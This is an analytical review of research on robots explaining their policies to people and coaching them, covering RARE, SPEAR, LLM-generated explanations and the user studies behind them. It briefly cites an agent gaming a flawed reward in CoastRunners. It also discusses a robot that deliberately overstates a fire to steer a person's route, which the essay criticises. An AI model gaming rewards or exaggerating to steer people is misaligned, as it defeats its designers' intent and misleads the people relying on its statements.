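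This method could answer "Why didn't you go left?", the corridor question that Hayes and Shah's method could not answer, because a formula can express that the robot is heading for the right end. It would not show that the right end is worth 100 and the left end 10. Two different goals can also produce the same behaviour, and the comparison cannot then identify which one the designers rewarded. The search can also get stuck on a formula that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Yuasa and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best few results. They demonstrated the method in simulations of capture-the-flag, car parking and robot navigation.

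Their formulas can be read directly as English, but a formula with several clauses becomes a sentence like "always, the second condition is false, and either the third is false or the fourth is true". An engineer checking a design could use that sentence, but most co-workers would need someone to rewrite it.

### Explaining a team of robots

When several robots work together, each following its own policy and seeing only the area around it, no single robot's log contains the order of events. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents ways to summarize such teams' policies and answer questions about them.

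To make a summary, the algorithm takes the list of tasks each robot completed, in order. It draws a point for each task and an arrow from each task to the next one on the same robot's list. If two robots share a task, it labels the point with both names. It then deletes any arrow between two tasks that a longer path also connects. Mathematicians call the result a Hasse diagram.

Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then helps rescue a victim, robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the same rescue, and robot 3 only checks the stairs. Arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the rescue. No path connects the rubble with the fire, so either task could have come first, and robot 3 could have checked the stairs at any time.

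To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?", the system simulates many runs and builds a diagram for each. A task with no path to or from the rescue counts as uncertain. As in Hayes and Shah's method, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm then finds the shortest condition that picks out the rescue. The template differs in using "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. The answer would be roughly "The rubble must be cleared and the fire must be put out. The stairs may need to be checked."

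The "may" is an improvement, since Hayes and Shah's sentences do not mark which parts are guesses. The "must" can still be too strong. If robot 1 always passes the rubble on its way to the victim, it will clear the rubble first in every run, whether or not the rescue requires it.

The system answers "why not" questions similarly, by comparing the situation in the question with runs in which the robots completed the task and reporting what was missing. When asked "What do the robots do after the stairs?", it lists the tasks that always follow directly and, separately, those that may follow.

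Boggess and colleagues compared their system with older methods on four simulated tasks. For summaries, the older method was a set of policy graphs, one for each robot. For answers, they applied Hayes and Shah's approach to each robot separately and merged the results. The table gives the sizes for the largest version of each task.

| Task | Robots | Points in new summary | Points in policy graphs | Conditions in new "when" answer | Conditions in older "when" answer |
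| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search and rescue | 9 | 8 | 534 | 9 must, 2 may | 54 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 must, 11 may | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 must, 153 may | 267 |
| Opening doors | 7 | 7 | 265 | 8 must, 3 may | 20 |

The summaries are less compact than they look, because each new diagram covers a single run, while the policy graphs cover 100. In search and rescue, those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The warehouse answer, which lists 153 things that may need to happen, would be useless to anyone working on the warehouse floor. In *Why?* (2021), which compared pictures of a policy with written explanations, several participants gave up on the written ones because they were too wordy.

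Two user studies then recruited participants through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 people used both kinds of summary. The new kind showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. It gave each plan's likelihood, a table of who does what, and a list of ordering rules in words. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with it and 3.1 with the policy graphs. They rated it significantly higher on completeness but not on understanding, satisfaction, trust or the other three scales.

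In the second, 21 people read answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions about search and rescue and then predicted what would happen. They did better with the new answers on all three question types, by more than two standard deviations, and rated the new answers higher on all seven scales. The extra "may" conditions did not slow them down.

Part of that large gap comes from the design of the test. One question asked participants to tick every task that could come next, but the older answers listed only tasks that were certain to come next, so participants couldn't learn from them which other tasks were possible. The study is good evidence that people can understand and use "may". It doesn't show that the new sentences are better in other ways, or that they would work for teams much larger than the four robots in the "when" question scenarios.

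### Language models as writers

An explanation built from a template can be hard to understand if the names inserted into it are unclear. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) describes a simulated robot that arranges blocks on a table and reports whether the assumptions behind its decisions hold and how likely it is to succeed. At one point, the robot reported a chance of success of about 0.05 and added that it would have been 0.75 if the status of "setup_grippable" were different. The researchers understood this because they had named the assumptions themselves. They acknowledged that other users would need translations and suggested testing whether language models could provide them.

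A language model can write fluently from almost any material, so the quality of its explanation depends on the material it receives. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to copy the agent's recorded choices. Each choice then corresponds to one path through the tree, which the language model puts into prose.

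Suppose the path is "person within two metres: yes; carrying a parcel: yes; action: wait". The model might write, "I am waiting because someone is close and I don't want to knock them with the parcel." The model invented the part about knocking them, since neither test is about collisions and the robot may have no reward for avoiding one. An explanation can also misdescribe the agent because the tree copies the agent badly, even if the model translates the path perfectly.

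To check for invented content, the researchers had participants mark any false statement or faulty reasoning before choosing between two explanations. Participants clearly preferred the language model's explanations to template ones, but they preferred explanations written by people to the model's and, presumably, to the templates'. The researchers also tested explanations that the model had written from the agent's states instead of a path. In interviews, some participants admitted that these did not match the agent's strategy but liked them as much or more, saying they could be true of some other agent. A preference for an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate.

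Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, used a language model to produce explanations for listeners who often cannot check them. Their four-legged robot guides blind people along a corridor and describes what it is doing. The robot follows a conventional route planner rather than a learned policy. The planner stores the robot's next positions, which makes the explanations easier to produce. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no stored plan, so someone would have to simulate its next moves, as Fukuchi and colleagues did.

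Every few seconds, the language model receives a list giving the type, distance and direction of each object the robot's camera has detected. In two of the three versions tested, it also receives the planned route. Its instructions are to reply in at most eight words and to describe distances as close, near or far. One published example reads "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." This reply breaks both of these instructions, because it is nine words long and gives the distance in metres.

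Twelve people took part. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each walked two routes with each version and rated the explanations out of five.

| What the model received | Seconds between comments | Satisfaction | 
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacles only | 3 | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | 3 | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period, and route | 2 | 3.26 |

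After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the second and third versions was significant. The third version spoke more often and used more camera images, so the study can't separate the two effects. Sighted participants did complain about how often it spoke, but the two visually impaired participants did not. One of those two also found exact distances hard to picture and preferred words such as "near", while some sighted participants wanted numbers. With only two visually impaired participants, these differences would need to be tested in a larger study.

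Satisfaction and trust were strongly correlated (0.95). Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations matter for building trust, but both scores came from one questionnaire after the walk, so people who enjoyed the walk may have given high marks throughout.

The more serious problem is that the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. Young and colleagues describe no step that checks a sentence before the robot speaks it. The model's input includes the route, so a short program could confirm that the route contains a left turn whenever a sentence includes "turn left". The camera software also failed to detect walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Checking sentences against the route would not catch these omissions.

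Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite, and one said it "wasn't guessing". Boggess and colleagues' participants, however, gave higher ratings to answers that expressed uncertainty. They were reading at a screen, whereas someone following a robot down a corridor has to decide at once whether to take the next step, and may find an uncertain answer much less helpful. But a language model can sound just as definite about a turn that doesn't exist, and a blind listener is unlikely to notice the error until the robot fails to turn.

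## Coaching a person by finding the reward they have missed

A robot that can describe its own policy helps a co-worker predict what it will do, but the description doesn't address the co-worker's mistakes, which can ruin a shared task just as easily. Tabrez and colleagues therefore had a robot explain the task instead of its policy. They call this kind of help reward coaching and their method Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE).

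Tabrez and colleagues base RARE on the assumption that a person who acts badly is reasoning well from an incomplete reward function. She can plan, but she doesn't know about something that earns or loses reward. If the robot works out what she is missing and tells her, she can find a better policy herself.

Other researchers had instead assumed that people misjudge the effects of their actions, and built a system that corrects a person's control inputs without telling her. That works only if the machine shares the controls. When the mistake is a decision in a puzzle, there are no control inputs to correct, so the robot has to change what the person knows.

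Correcting a person's idea of the reward also helps her in more situations than correcting a single move. "Go right" helps her in one cell of a grid, but "there is a reward of 100 in the top right corner" helps her from every cell, even if something later blocks her usual route. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that a reward function usually describes a task more briefly and robustly than a policy does. A coach with time for only one sentence can therefore expect to help more by describing a reward than by correcting a move.

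### Inferring what a person knows

RARE starts from a reward function that its designers have divided into factors. For each factor, the robot keeps a comprehension feature, a yes-or-no variable that records whether the person knows about it. These features become part of the state, so two people standing in the same cell are in different states if one knows about every reward and the other knows about only some of them.

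In Tabrez and colleagues' example grid, the top left corner is worth 10 and the top right corner 100. A person may know about both rewards, only the left one, only the right one, or neither, and each of these four states of knowledge predicts different behaviour.

| Knows about the 10 | Knows about the 100 | What a rational person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Has no reason to prefer any direction |
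| Yes | No | Goes to the top left |
| No | Yes | Goes to the top right |
| Yes | Yes | Goes to the top right |

Suppose the person starts in the bottom row, midway between the corners. Her first step is straight up, which brings her closer to both rewards and so doesn't show which one she is heading for. Her next step is to the left, toward the 10, so if she is rational, she probably doesn't know about the 100. If she had stepped right instead, the robot couldn't have told whether she knew about the 10, but this wouldn't matter, because a person on her way to the 100 loses nothing by not knowing about the 10.

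The robot makes this inference with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between states according to fixed probabilities and produces observable signs, and it can be used to calculate how likely a given series of signs is. RARE has one such model for each candidate reward function. To build each model, the robot trains a policy on that reward function and combines the policy with the probabilities of what each action leads to. The model then simulates a person who knows about those rewards but not the others. The robot calculates how likely each simulated person would have been to make the moves it has just seen.

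Suppose every model gives a first step upwards a probability of 0.5. The model of someone who knows only about the reward of 10 gives the next step, to the left, a probability of 0.4, while the model of someone who knows about both rewards gives it 0.02, to allow for an occasional mistake. The likelihood of the two moves together is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 under the first model and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 under the second, so the moves are 20 times as likely if the person has missed the reward of 100.

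### A flaw in the formula

The robot next has to turn these likelihoods into a degree of belief. Tabrez and colleagues propose a softmax, a formula that raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight of model i = exp(Pᵢ) / Σ exp(Pⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is the likelihood of the person's moves under model i, and the sum runs over all the models. They say this makes the robot's estimate proportional to the likelihood, but it doesn't. With only the two models above, the weights are

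exp(0.20) / (exp(0.20) + exp(0.01)) ≈ 0.55

for the person who has missed the 100 and 0.45 for the person who knows about both. Dividing each likelihood by their total, which would make the weights proportional, gives 0.95 and 0.05. Evidence of 20 to 1 has become close to an even bet.

More evidence makes this worse, because the likelihood of a series of moves is a product of probabilities and shrinks as the series gets longer. If the person makes further moves that point just as strongly to the same conclusion, the likelihoods fall to 0.04 and 0.0001. Dividing by the total then gives the correct model a weight of more than 0.99, but the softmax gives it 0.51. Even if one model gave every move a probability of 1 and the other gave them 0, the softmax weight could not exceed 0.73.

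Taking the logarithm of each likelihood first would solve the problem, because exp(log P) is P. The missing logarithm may just be a mistake in the write-up.

Another problem with the formula is that its right side does not include the state. Tabrez and colleagues write the left side as the probability of an observation given the state, but as written, that probability is the same whatever the person knows. The robot therefore can't learn anything about the person's knowledge from an observation, because it could do so only if the observation were more probable in some hidden states than in others. In their text, they instead say that a model should be more probable when its reward function matches the person's comprehension features. A working program presumably includes a step that the formula leaves out.

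### Deciding whether to speak

The robot is also doing the task, so each interruption takes time away from its own work. RARE models the choice between working and talking as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see part of the state and has to act on probabilities. The hidden part here is the person's comprehension features. The robot can take physical actions, such as picking up an object, and social ones, such as telling the person about a reward. A social action doesn't advance the task directly, but it can change a comprehension feature from "no" to "yes" and so improve what the person does afterwards.

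In a simplified version of the decision, using the numbers from the grid, a person who has missed the 100 will collect 10, so telling her about it is worth 90. If the robot is 95% sure that she has missed it, speaking is worth about 86 on average. At 55%, it is worth about 50. If an interruption reduces the reward by 60, the robot should speak in the first case and stay silent in the second, so the choice between the two formulas could determine whether she gets help. A full POMDP also includes the option of waiting for another move, which would make the robot more certain but might leave the person too little time to change course.

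The robot chooses what to say using rollouts, which are simulated runs of a policy from the current state to the end of the task. It first simulates how it believes the person would act and adds up the true rewards she would collect. It then adds one missing factor at a time to her reward function and simulates the policy she would follow if she knew about that factor. The robot mentions the factor that raises the total most. In the printed algorithm, the line that should save the best total so far assigns the values the wrong way round, so the program would keep the last correction that helps, although the text makes clear that it should keep the best one.

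The chosen correction goes into a template for a warning that the person's intended action will make the task fail in a certain state because of a certain reward factor. Designers write the phrases for actions, states and factors in advance. The published algorithm covers only rewards that arrive at the end of a task, such as those in the two corners of the grid. For the grid, the advice in *An Explainable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enabling Robots to Coach Humans*, a plain-language account of the method by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, is that the person won't get the best reward and that there is a better one in the top right corner.

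Tabrez and colleagues have the robot offer one correction at a time, an idea they took from earlier studies of people correcting robots. This keeps each message short, but some corrections only help in pairs. Suppose the person knows only about a reward of 10, and the shortest route to a reward of 100 crosses a spot with a penalty of 200. If the robot tells her only about the larger reward, she will walk across that spot and finish with −100. If it tells her only about the penalty, she will still go to the 10, because she knows of no other reward. Neither message alone would get her more than 10, so the algorithm offers no correction, although with both she could take a longer route and collect 100.

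### Too many possible gaps

Each reward factor is either known or unknown to the person, so n factors allow 2ⁿ candidate reward functions, the same doubling that limits how many predicates Hayes and Shah can use. Each candidate also needs its own trained policy and hidden Markov model, so two factors require four of each and 20 require more than a million. The POMDP grows at the same rate because it needs a separate state for each physical situation under each combination of known factors. A grid of nine cells has 36 states with two factors and over nine million with 20.

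Tabrez and Hayes acknowledge in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that RARE easily becomes intractable, meaning no computer could finish the calculation in a useful time. They suggest grouping similar states, replacing the reward function with a simpler approximation, or making assumptions about what the person already knows.

Such assumptions can save a great deal of computation. If a robot assumes that hospital staff know 17 of the 20 factors, it needs only eight models. But if a new nurse has missed one of the 17, none of the eight will represent her. The robot will choose the closest one and may tell her about a reward she already knows.

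### The Sudoku study

To test RARE with people, Tabrez and colleagues designed a version of Sudoku that a person and a robot solve together with coloured blocks. The robot was a Sawyer industrial arm, and the board was a six-by-six grid marked on a table. The blocks came in six colours. No colour could appear twice in the same row, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. The person and the robot worked at the same time from opposite sides. Each filled three rows, starting with the nearest, so they met in the middle, where their choices affected each other most.

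A legal move in this game can make the board impossible to finish. Suppose a row has one empty cell left and lacks only green. If a green block is already next to that cell, nothing can go there, and the mistake was made several moves earlier. Blocks could not be moved once placed, so nobody could undo such a mistake.

Before placing a block, each participant had to put it in a staging area and solve a multiplication problem. This pause gave the robot time to warn the participant if the block would make the game impossible to finish. The robot could tell because it had learned every solution to the board in advance. After hearing a warning, the participant could still place the block or return it and choose another.

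The robot warned one group only that the move would lead to failure. It gave another group the same warning and named the rule that would eventually be broken. The published results cover 10 people in each of these groups. The other six of the 26 participants never made a move that called for a warning, and Tabrez and colleagues treated them as a third group called "no interruption".

All 26 participants came from a university, had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and were between 18 and 30 years old. They rated their familiarity with robots at 5.08 out of 7 on average. They were new to this puzzle, but they weren't typical of the people who might encounter a robot in a hospital or warehouse.

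After the game, participants answered questions about the robot on seven-point scales. Tabrez and colleagues combined the answers into scores for helpfulness, intelligence and sociability. The F values below compare the variation between the groups with the variation within them.

| Score | All three groups | Reason against warning only | Reason against no interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
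| Helpfulness | F(2, 23) = 7.23, p < 0.004 | p < 0.009 | p = 0.013 |
| Intelligence | F(2, 23) = 6.99, p < 0.005 | p = 0.225 | p = 0.003 |
| Sociability | p = 0.1 | Not reported | Not reported |

Participants found the robot more helpful when it gave a reason. Tabrez and colleagues had also predicted that participants who got a reason would find the robot more intelligent than both other groups did. They count this prediction as confirmed, but the difference from the warning-only group was not significant.

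The comparisons with the no-interruption group are hard to interpret because people were in it for playing without error, not by random assignment. They probably differed from the others in skill, and they had never heard the robot give advice, so it's not surprising that they rated it less helpful. The fair comparison is between the two groups that received warnings. Both were treated the same until the first warning, so leaving out people who never needed one shouldn't favour either group. However, Tabrez and colleagues do not report that they assigned people to these two groups at random.

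Eight of the 10 games in the warning-only group ended because the participant made the board impossible to finish, compared with two of the 10 in the group that heard reasons. Tabrez and colleagues had expected the unexplained warnings only to slow people down. They report no significance test for the difference, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. With such small groups, the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

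The robot warned people before every fatal move, so a game could end on one only if someone placed the block despite the warning. The number of games that ended this way therefore measures whether people followed the advice, and is weak evidence of whether they understood the game better. A participant who always followed the advice would have finished in either group, even without understanding the game.

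*Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) takes the result as evidence that people trust a robot more when it explains its corrections. The participants' comments support this. Several in the warning-only group said they hadn't believed the robot because it gave no reasons, and one thought its response looked "hard coded". But a reason also gives the player information about the problem. A player who hears that two blocks of the same colour will end up touching can check the board, whereas a player who hears only that the move will fail has to find the problem herself. To separate the effect of trust from that of information, the experiment would have needed a group that heard an uninformative reason, such as "because I have calculated it".

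Of the two players who failed even though the robot gave them reasons, one was so absorbed in the game that he or she heard only a sound from the robot, and the other had started to treat the robot as an opponent. A robot that marks a reward factor as known once it has mentioned it would be wrong about both players.

The study also does not show that a robot needs RARE to give this kind of advice. Both groups played with the same system, so the study compared two ways of wording a warning. A simple puzzle solver could have checked after each move whether any solution remained, and named the rule that would be broken. RARE's distinctive claim is that it can work out what a person doesn't know, and testing that would require comparing its guesses with what the participants actually didn't know.

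*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes a set of techniques for assessing how well people understand a reward function. Tabrez and colleagues could have used a simpler check, counting the warnings each participant needed, since players should stop making a kind of mistake once the robot has corrected the misunderstanding behind it. They list the number of interruptions among their measures but don't report it. Participants also didn't play a second game without the robot, which would have been a test like the one Elizalde and colleagues gave their trainee operators.

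### Missing a rule or failing to look ahead

Before the game, the researchers taught participants the rules and checked their understanding with one-move puzzles. During the game, RARE considered three reward factors: the row rule, the rule about touching blocks, and victory. Participants had therefore already shown that they knew the rules, even though their errors were supposed to be explained by not knowing them.

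Some of them may have forgotten a rule while multiplying. But the errors the robot was there to prevent were often moves that broke no rule yet. A person who knows every rule can still make such a move if she doesn't see where it leads. The one-move puzzles could not reveal this weakness because they required no foresight.

People playing an unfamiliar game seem to look only a short way ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play each other at 40 board games that were new to almost all of them, plus noughts and crosses. They compared the players' 9,892 moves with the predictions of three models: one that chose moves at random, one that searched about five moves deep, and one that searched a single move ahead and scored the result by whether it brought the player closer to winning or blocked the opponent.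 The one-move model fit the players' moves best in 37 of the 41 games. The finding may not fully apply to a cooperative puzzle, because all the games were competitive and deeper search did about as well in their later stages. But it describes people who know the rules and want to win, yet still miss what will happen a few moves later.

Other evidence suggests that people can look further ahead when they have to. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) analysed 65 people who had attempted at least 80 of 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle required them to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. They could solve some puzzles by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required a plan covering up to eight gems. Their first attempts best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead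 as the puzzle demanded. However, they solved fewer of the puzzles that required deeper plans, and unlike the Sudoku players, they could go back and try another path.

Ordinary Sudoku also takes more than knowledge of the rules. Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose in *The psychological puzzle of Sudoku* (2008) that solvers gradually learn tactics of differing difficulty. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of their research, hard puzzles require a player to keep several possible digits in mind for a cell and reason from those, and some people give up before they learn to do this.

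One participant coached by the robot reported having "learnt to think of moves ahead". This fits a failure to look ahead better than a missing rule. A simple experiment could test the two explanations by leaving a card with the rules beside the board. The card should prevent most errors if players have missed or forgotten a rule, but make little difference if they fail to look ahead.

RARE's advice may be useful even if its diagnosis is wrong. "This will leave two blue blocks touching" helps both a player who has forgotten the rule and one who knows it but hasn't looked that far ahead. In the grid, a sentence about the 100 could remind someone of a reward she knew about but hadn't considered. This is probably the best defence of the method, and it would explain why the Sudoku group that heard reasons did so well even though they already knew all the rules.

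The diagnosis matters more after the robot mentions the rule about touching blocks, because the robot will then model the player as knowing the rule and predict that she will play well. If her real problem is not planning far enough ahead, she will soon make a similar mistake, and none of the robot's candidate reward functions will explain it. She might benefit more from advice on how to play, such as checking which colours will be left for the last cell in a row. RARE can't select such advice because the advice isn't about a reward.

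### Why watching longer does not help

A robot can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person lacks knowledge or foresight, however long it observes her. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example very similar to RARE's grid. A person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a poor reward nearby because the better one is beyond that range. A robot that assumes she is almost rational will conclude that she doesn't think the nearby reward is much worse. RARE would conclude that she doesn't know about the better one. Both would be wrong because neither accounts for how far ahead she looks. In simulations of random decision processes and of driving, a wrong assumption about how people reason did much more harm to such inferences than differences between kinds of irrational behaviour did.

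Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, including all her biases. Her policy π is then

p(R) = π

They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The step to the left in RARE's grid, for instance, fits a good planner who knows only about the reward of 10. It also fits a short-sighted planner who knows about both rewards, or someone who knows about both and deliberately chooses the smaller one. The result holds even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so watching the person for longer can't remove the ambiguity.

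Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't work here either. For any sensible account of a person's rewards and biases, there is another of about the same complexity in which she has exactly the opposite rewards and plans to get as little of them as possible. Some absurd accounts, such as that she has no preferences and merely follows her policy, are even simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them.

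RARE assumes that people plan well and that they know some or all of the true rewards. The proof means that the robot can't test these assumptions by observing moves, though they may still be true. Somebody has to test them another way, and the easiest is to ask the person. If the person in the grid says she knows about the 100, the robot can rule out the explanation that RARE would otherwise choose.

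The assumptions can be useful without being perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small, specially constructed errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But it also identifies reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. RARE is partly protected because it can only choose a reward from a fixed list. If planning errors are as common as the studies of new games suggest, however, it will often choose the wrong one.

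Tabrez and colleagues' example of the drone operator shows how easily other errors can look like a missing reward. Suppose she sends a drone beyond its range. She surely knows that losing a drone is bad, but she doesn't know how far it can fly, which is a fact about what her action leads to. A designer could represent this as a missing penalty for every point out of range, and the robot's warning would then be useful. But RARE assumes that the operator already understands the consequences of her actions, and Tabrez and colleagues kept that assumption in their later method for generating corrections faster.

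### When the robot is wrong about the reward

RARE also assumes that the robot knows the complete and correct reward function. This is reasonable in a puzzle with fixed rules, but elsewhere designers often get the reward wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that scored highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. A RARE coach that had learned from the same score would infer that a person who finished the race had missed a reward, and would advise her to go round in circles.

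Less obvious versions of this problem could occur at work. Suppose a nurse takes a longer route to avoid waking a patient, and the robot's reward function contains nothing about sleeping patients. The robot can't consider that she may know about a reward it has missed. If it has a reward factor for speed, it may conclude that she doesn't know speed matters and correct her. The Sudoku study suggests that people may be more likely to follow such advice when it comes with a reason.

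Researchers have also studied the opposite situation, in which the robot is missing part of the reward. Sanneman and Shah argue that people can teach an agent more efficiently if they can see what it has got wrong about their rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature of the task it is unsure about and then asks a person to demonstrate. The paper compares this with asking without an explanation and with showing the person what the robot would currently do before asking. A method like this could complement RARE, since neither the nurse nor the robot has the whole reward function. Tabrez and colleagues raise a similar possibility for two robots that each have part of the reward function, but they leave it for future research.

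People can also believe in rewards that don't exist. RARE does not cover this case, because every candidate reward function contains some or all of the true factors and nothing else. Tabrez and colleagues also assume that a person who knows about a reward knows its correct size, so the method does not cover someone who thinks the top right corner is worth 5 instead of 100.

Players of the Sudoku game could easily make this kind of mistake. In ordinary Sudoku, a digit can't appear twice in a column, but the version with coloured blocks has no such rule. A regular Sudoku player might avoid repeating a colour in a column out of habit, run out of choices and place a block that makes the board impossible to finish. It would help her most to learn that columns don't matter. But RARE's explanations could cover only victory, the row rule and the rule about touching blocks, because its list has no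 other factors.

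## What to tell a person being coached, and when

RARE, the coaching method from 2019, corrects one mistake at a time. Tabrez later described it as time-consuming and its explanations as lacking context. The most precise explanation may not help the person being coached. Tabrez gave the example of a visitor in a burning building, who may not know which way to go if she hears that there is a fire near Conference Room 3. She can act at once on "The north half of the building is on fire", although that sentence is less accurate.

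### Choosing words that change a route

Tabrez and colleagues designed SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Explanation for Augmenting Rewards) to make this choice. It keeps RARE's assumption that a person plans well from an incorrect reward function. In its main example, the person knows some of a building's exits but not where the fires are.

The program estimates her reward function from the exits she has found, then simulates the route she would take. It adds up the true rewards along this route, and if the total falls to a set threshold, it marks the state where this happens as one she needs to hear about. A fire in a wing she would never enter doesn't lower the total, so the program doesn't mark it.

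Next, the program has to describe the recorded states using communicable predicates. Hayes and Shah look for a description that covers the right states and no others. SPEAR solves an integer program, a problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. It minimizes

Σ cⱼxⱼ + L Σ Σ vₖⱼxⱼ

subject to

Σ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every recorded state i

Here xⱼ is 1 if the message includes phrase j and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for including the phrase, cⱼ, can be its length, so the first term keeps the message short. In the second term, vₖⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers step k of the safe route the person should take, and L is a large number, so a message that would warn her away from that route scores very badly. In the constraint, uᵢⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers recorded state i, so every recorded state must be covered by at least one chosen phrase.

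Suppose a person's route passes two fires, one by the lift and one by the copier, and the robot has four phrases. The cost is the number of words, and L is 100.

| Phrase | Cost | Covers lift fire | Covers copier fire | Steps of safe route covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "beside the lift" | 3 | Yes | No | 0 |
| "beside the copier" | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| "in the centre hallway" | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
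| "upstairs" | 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 |

"Beside the lift" alone breaks the constraint because it leaves out the copier fire. The first two phrases together satisfy it and score 6. "Upstairs" is the shortest, but it also covers two steps of the safe route, so it scores 1 + 100 × 2 = 201. The program picks "in the centre hallway", which has the lowest score, 4.

If "upstairs" were the only phrase available, the program would treat those two steps as dangerous too and look for another way out that the word doesn't cover. It could send her on a longer route because no available phrase describes the shorter one. If no set of phrases covers the recorded states, the robot gives no advice.

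On maps where the first solution was good enough, SPEAR could choose from nearly 10,000 predicates within 50 seconds. Tabrez and colleagues report that Hayes and Shah's method took 60 to 120 seconds for 10 predicates on similar hardware. SPEAR's running time grew linearly, not exponentially, with the number of predicates. In one set of maps, a larger vocabulary made it much faster because a new phrase let it find a good description in fewer attempts.

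SPEAR saves time by working out in advance which states each predicate covers and by accepting descriptions that cover too much, so the two methods don't solve quite the same problem. SPEAR also counts a combination such as "in the central hallway and has a fire extinguisher" as a separate predicate. If designers allow every combination, 13 basic tests produce 8,191 predicates.

The evacuation tests were entirely simulated. The reward was +100 for reaching an exit, -100 for entering a fire, and -1 for each step. Total rewards rose substantially after SPEAR's messages, but the simulated person believed every message and replanned perfectly. In the one physical demonstration, the listener was another robot, which was about to throw away an energy drink. Tabrez wrote in 2024 that studies with people were still under way.

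### A partly false sentence that gives the right route

In the published evacuation example, two cells of the central hallway are on fire and the robot says, "The center hallway is on fire." The simulated person then believes in several fires that don't exist, but she takes the best route out. The integer program allows this because it penalizes false alarms only along the route she is meant to take.

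The case for saying "the hallway is on fire" is that she needs to get out, and an exact account would take longer and require her to know the building. No predicate in the example picks out only the two burning cells, so a method that required an exact description could not produce one. Short descriptions of large places are usually loose anyway, and few listeners would take this one to mean that every square metre of the hallway is burning.

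The objection is that the program has checked the sentence against only one person's route. She may repeat it to a colleague whose only way out is through the part of the hallway that isn't burning. She may also see that part herself and doubt the robot's next warning. If the robot has misjudged where she was going, it has given her a false belief without improving her route. Tabrez and colleagues describe their aim as "manipulating" another agent's policy, and a person who knew this would have reason to wonder which of the robot's statements she could rely on.

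The conflict is easy to avoid in this example. "There is fire in the centre hallway" is true, about as short, and would make most people choose another route. SPEAR's own template, "There's a bad reward in" followed by a place, is closer to this wording. The designers could also add a small penalty for every safe state a phrase covers, so that the program would choose the most accurate of several equally useful messages. The false version has an advantage only if the listener would risk the hallway after hearing the true one. The robot would then be exaggerating to make her obey, which is harder to defend than simplifying to help her understand.

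### Showing the way or showing the evidence

A robot can also show a person the information it has and let her decide what to do. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022), in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, compared this with telling her what to do. They built a version of the computer game Minesweeper on a floor, with a nine-by-five grid of cardboard boxes and four hidden mines. The player wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to her view of the room, and walked from box to box to find and defuse the mines. A virtual drone flew ahead and tested three boxes for each of her moves.

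The drone ran a program called MARS (Min-entropy Algorithm for Robot-supplied Suggestions), which keeps a probability for every box and updates it after each reading. Its sensor gave a false alarm over 10% of empty boxes and missed 1% of mines. If every box starts with the same chance of holding a mine, that chance is 4 in 45, or about 9%. One positive reading raises it to

(0.99 × 0.09) / (0.99 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.91) ≈ 0.49

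MARS rewards the drone for visiting boxes whose probability is close to 0.5, so the drone has an incentive to check this one again. A second positive reading would raise the probability to about 0.91, and a negative one would cut it to about 0.01. The new reading can completely change the player's best path. If she is standing between two suspected mines, she may have to go back the way she came.

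Each of the 19 participants played one round with arrows showing the recommended path, one with a heatmap colouring each box by its probability, and one with both.

| Guidance | Total time (seconds) | Time per move (seconds) | Average trust rank (3 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
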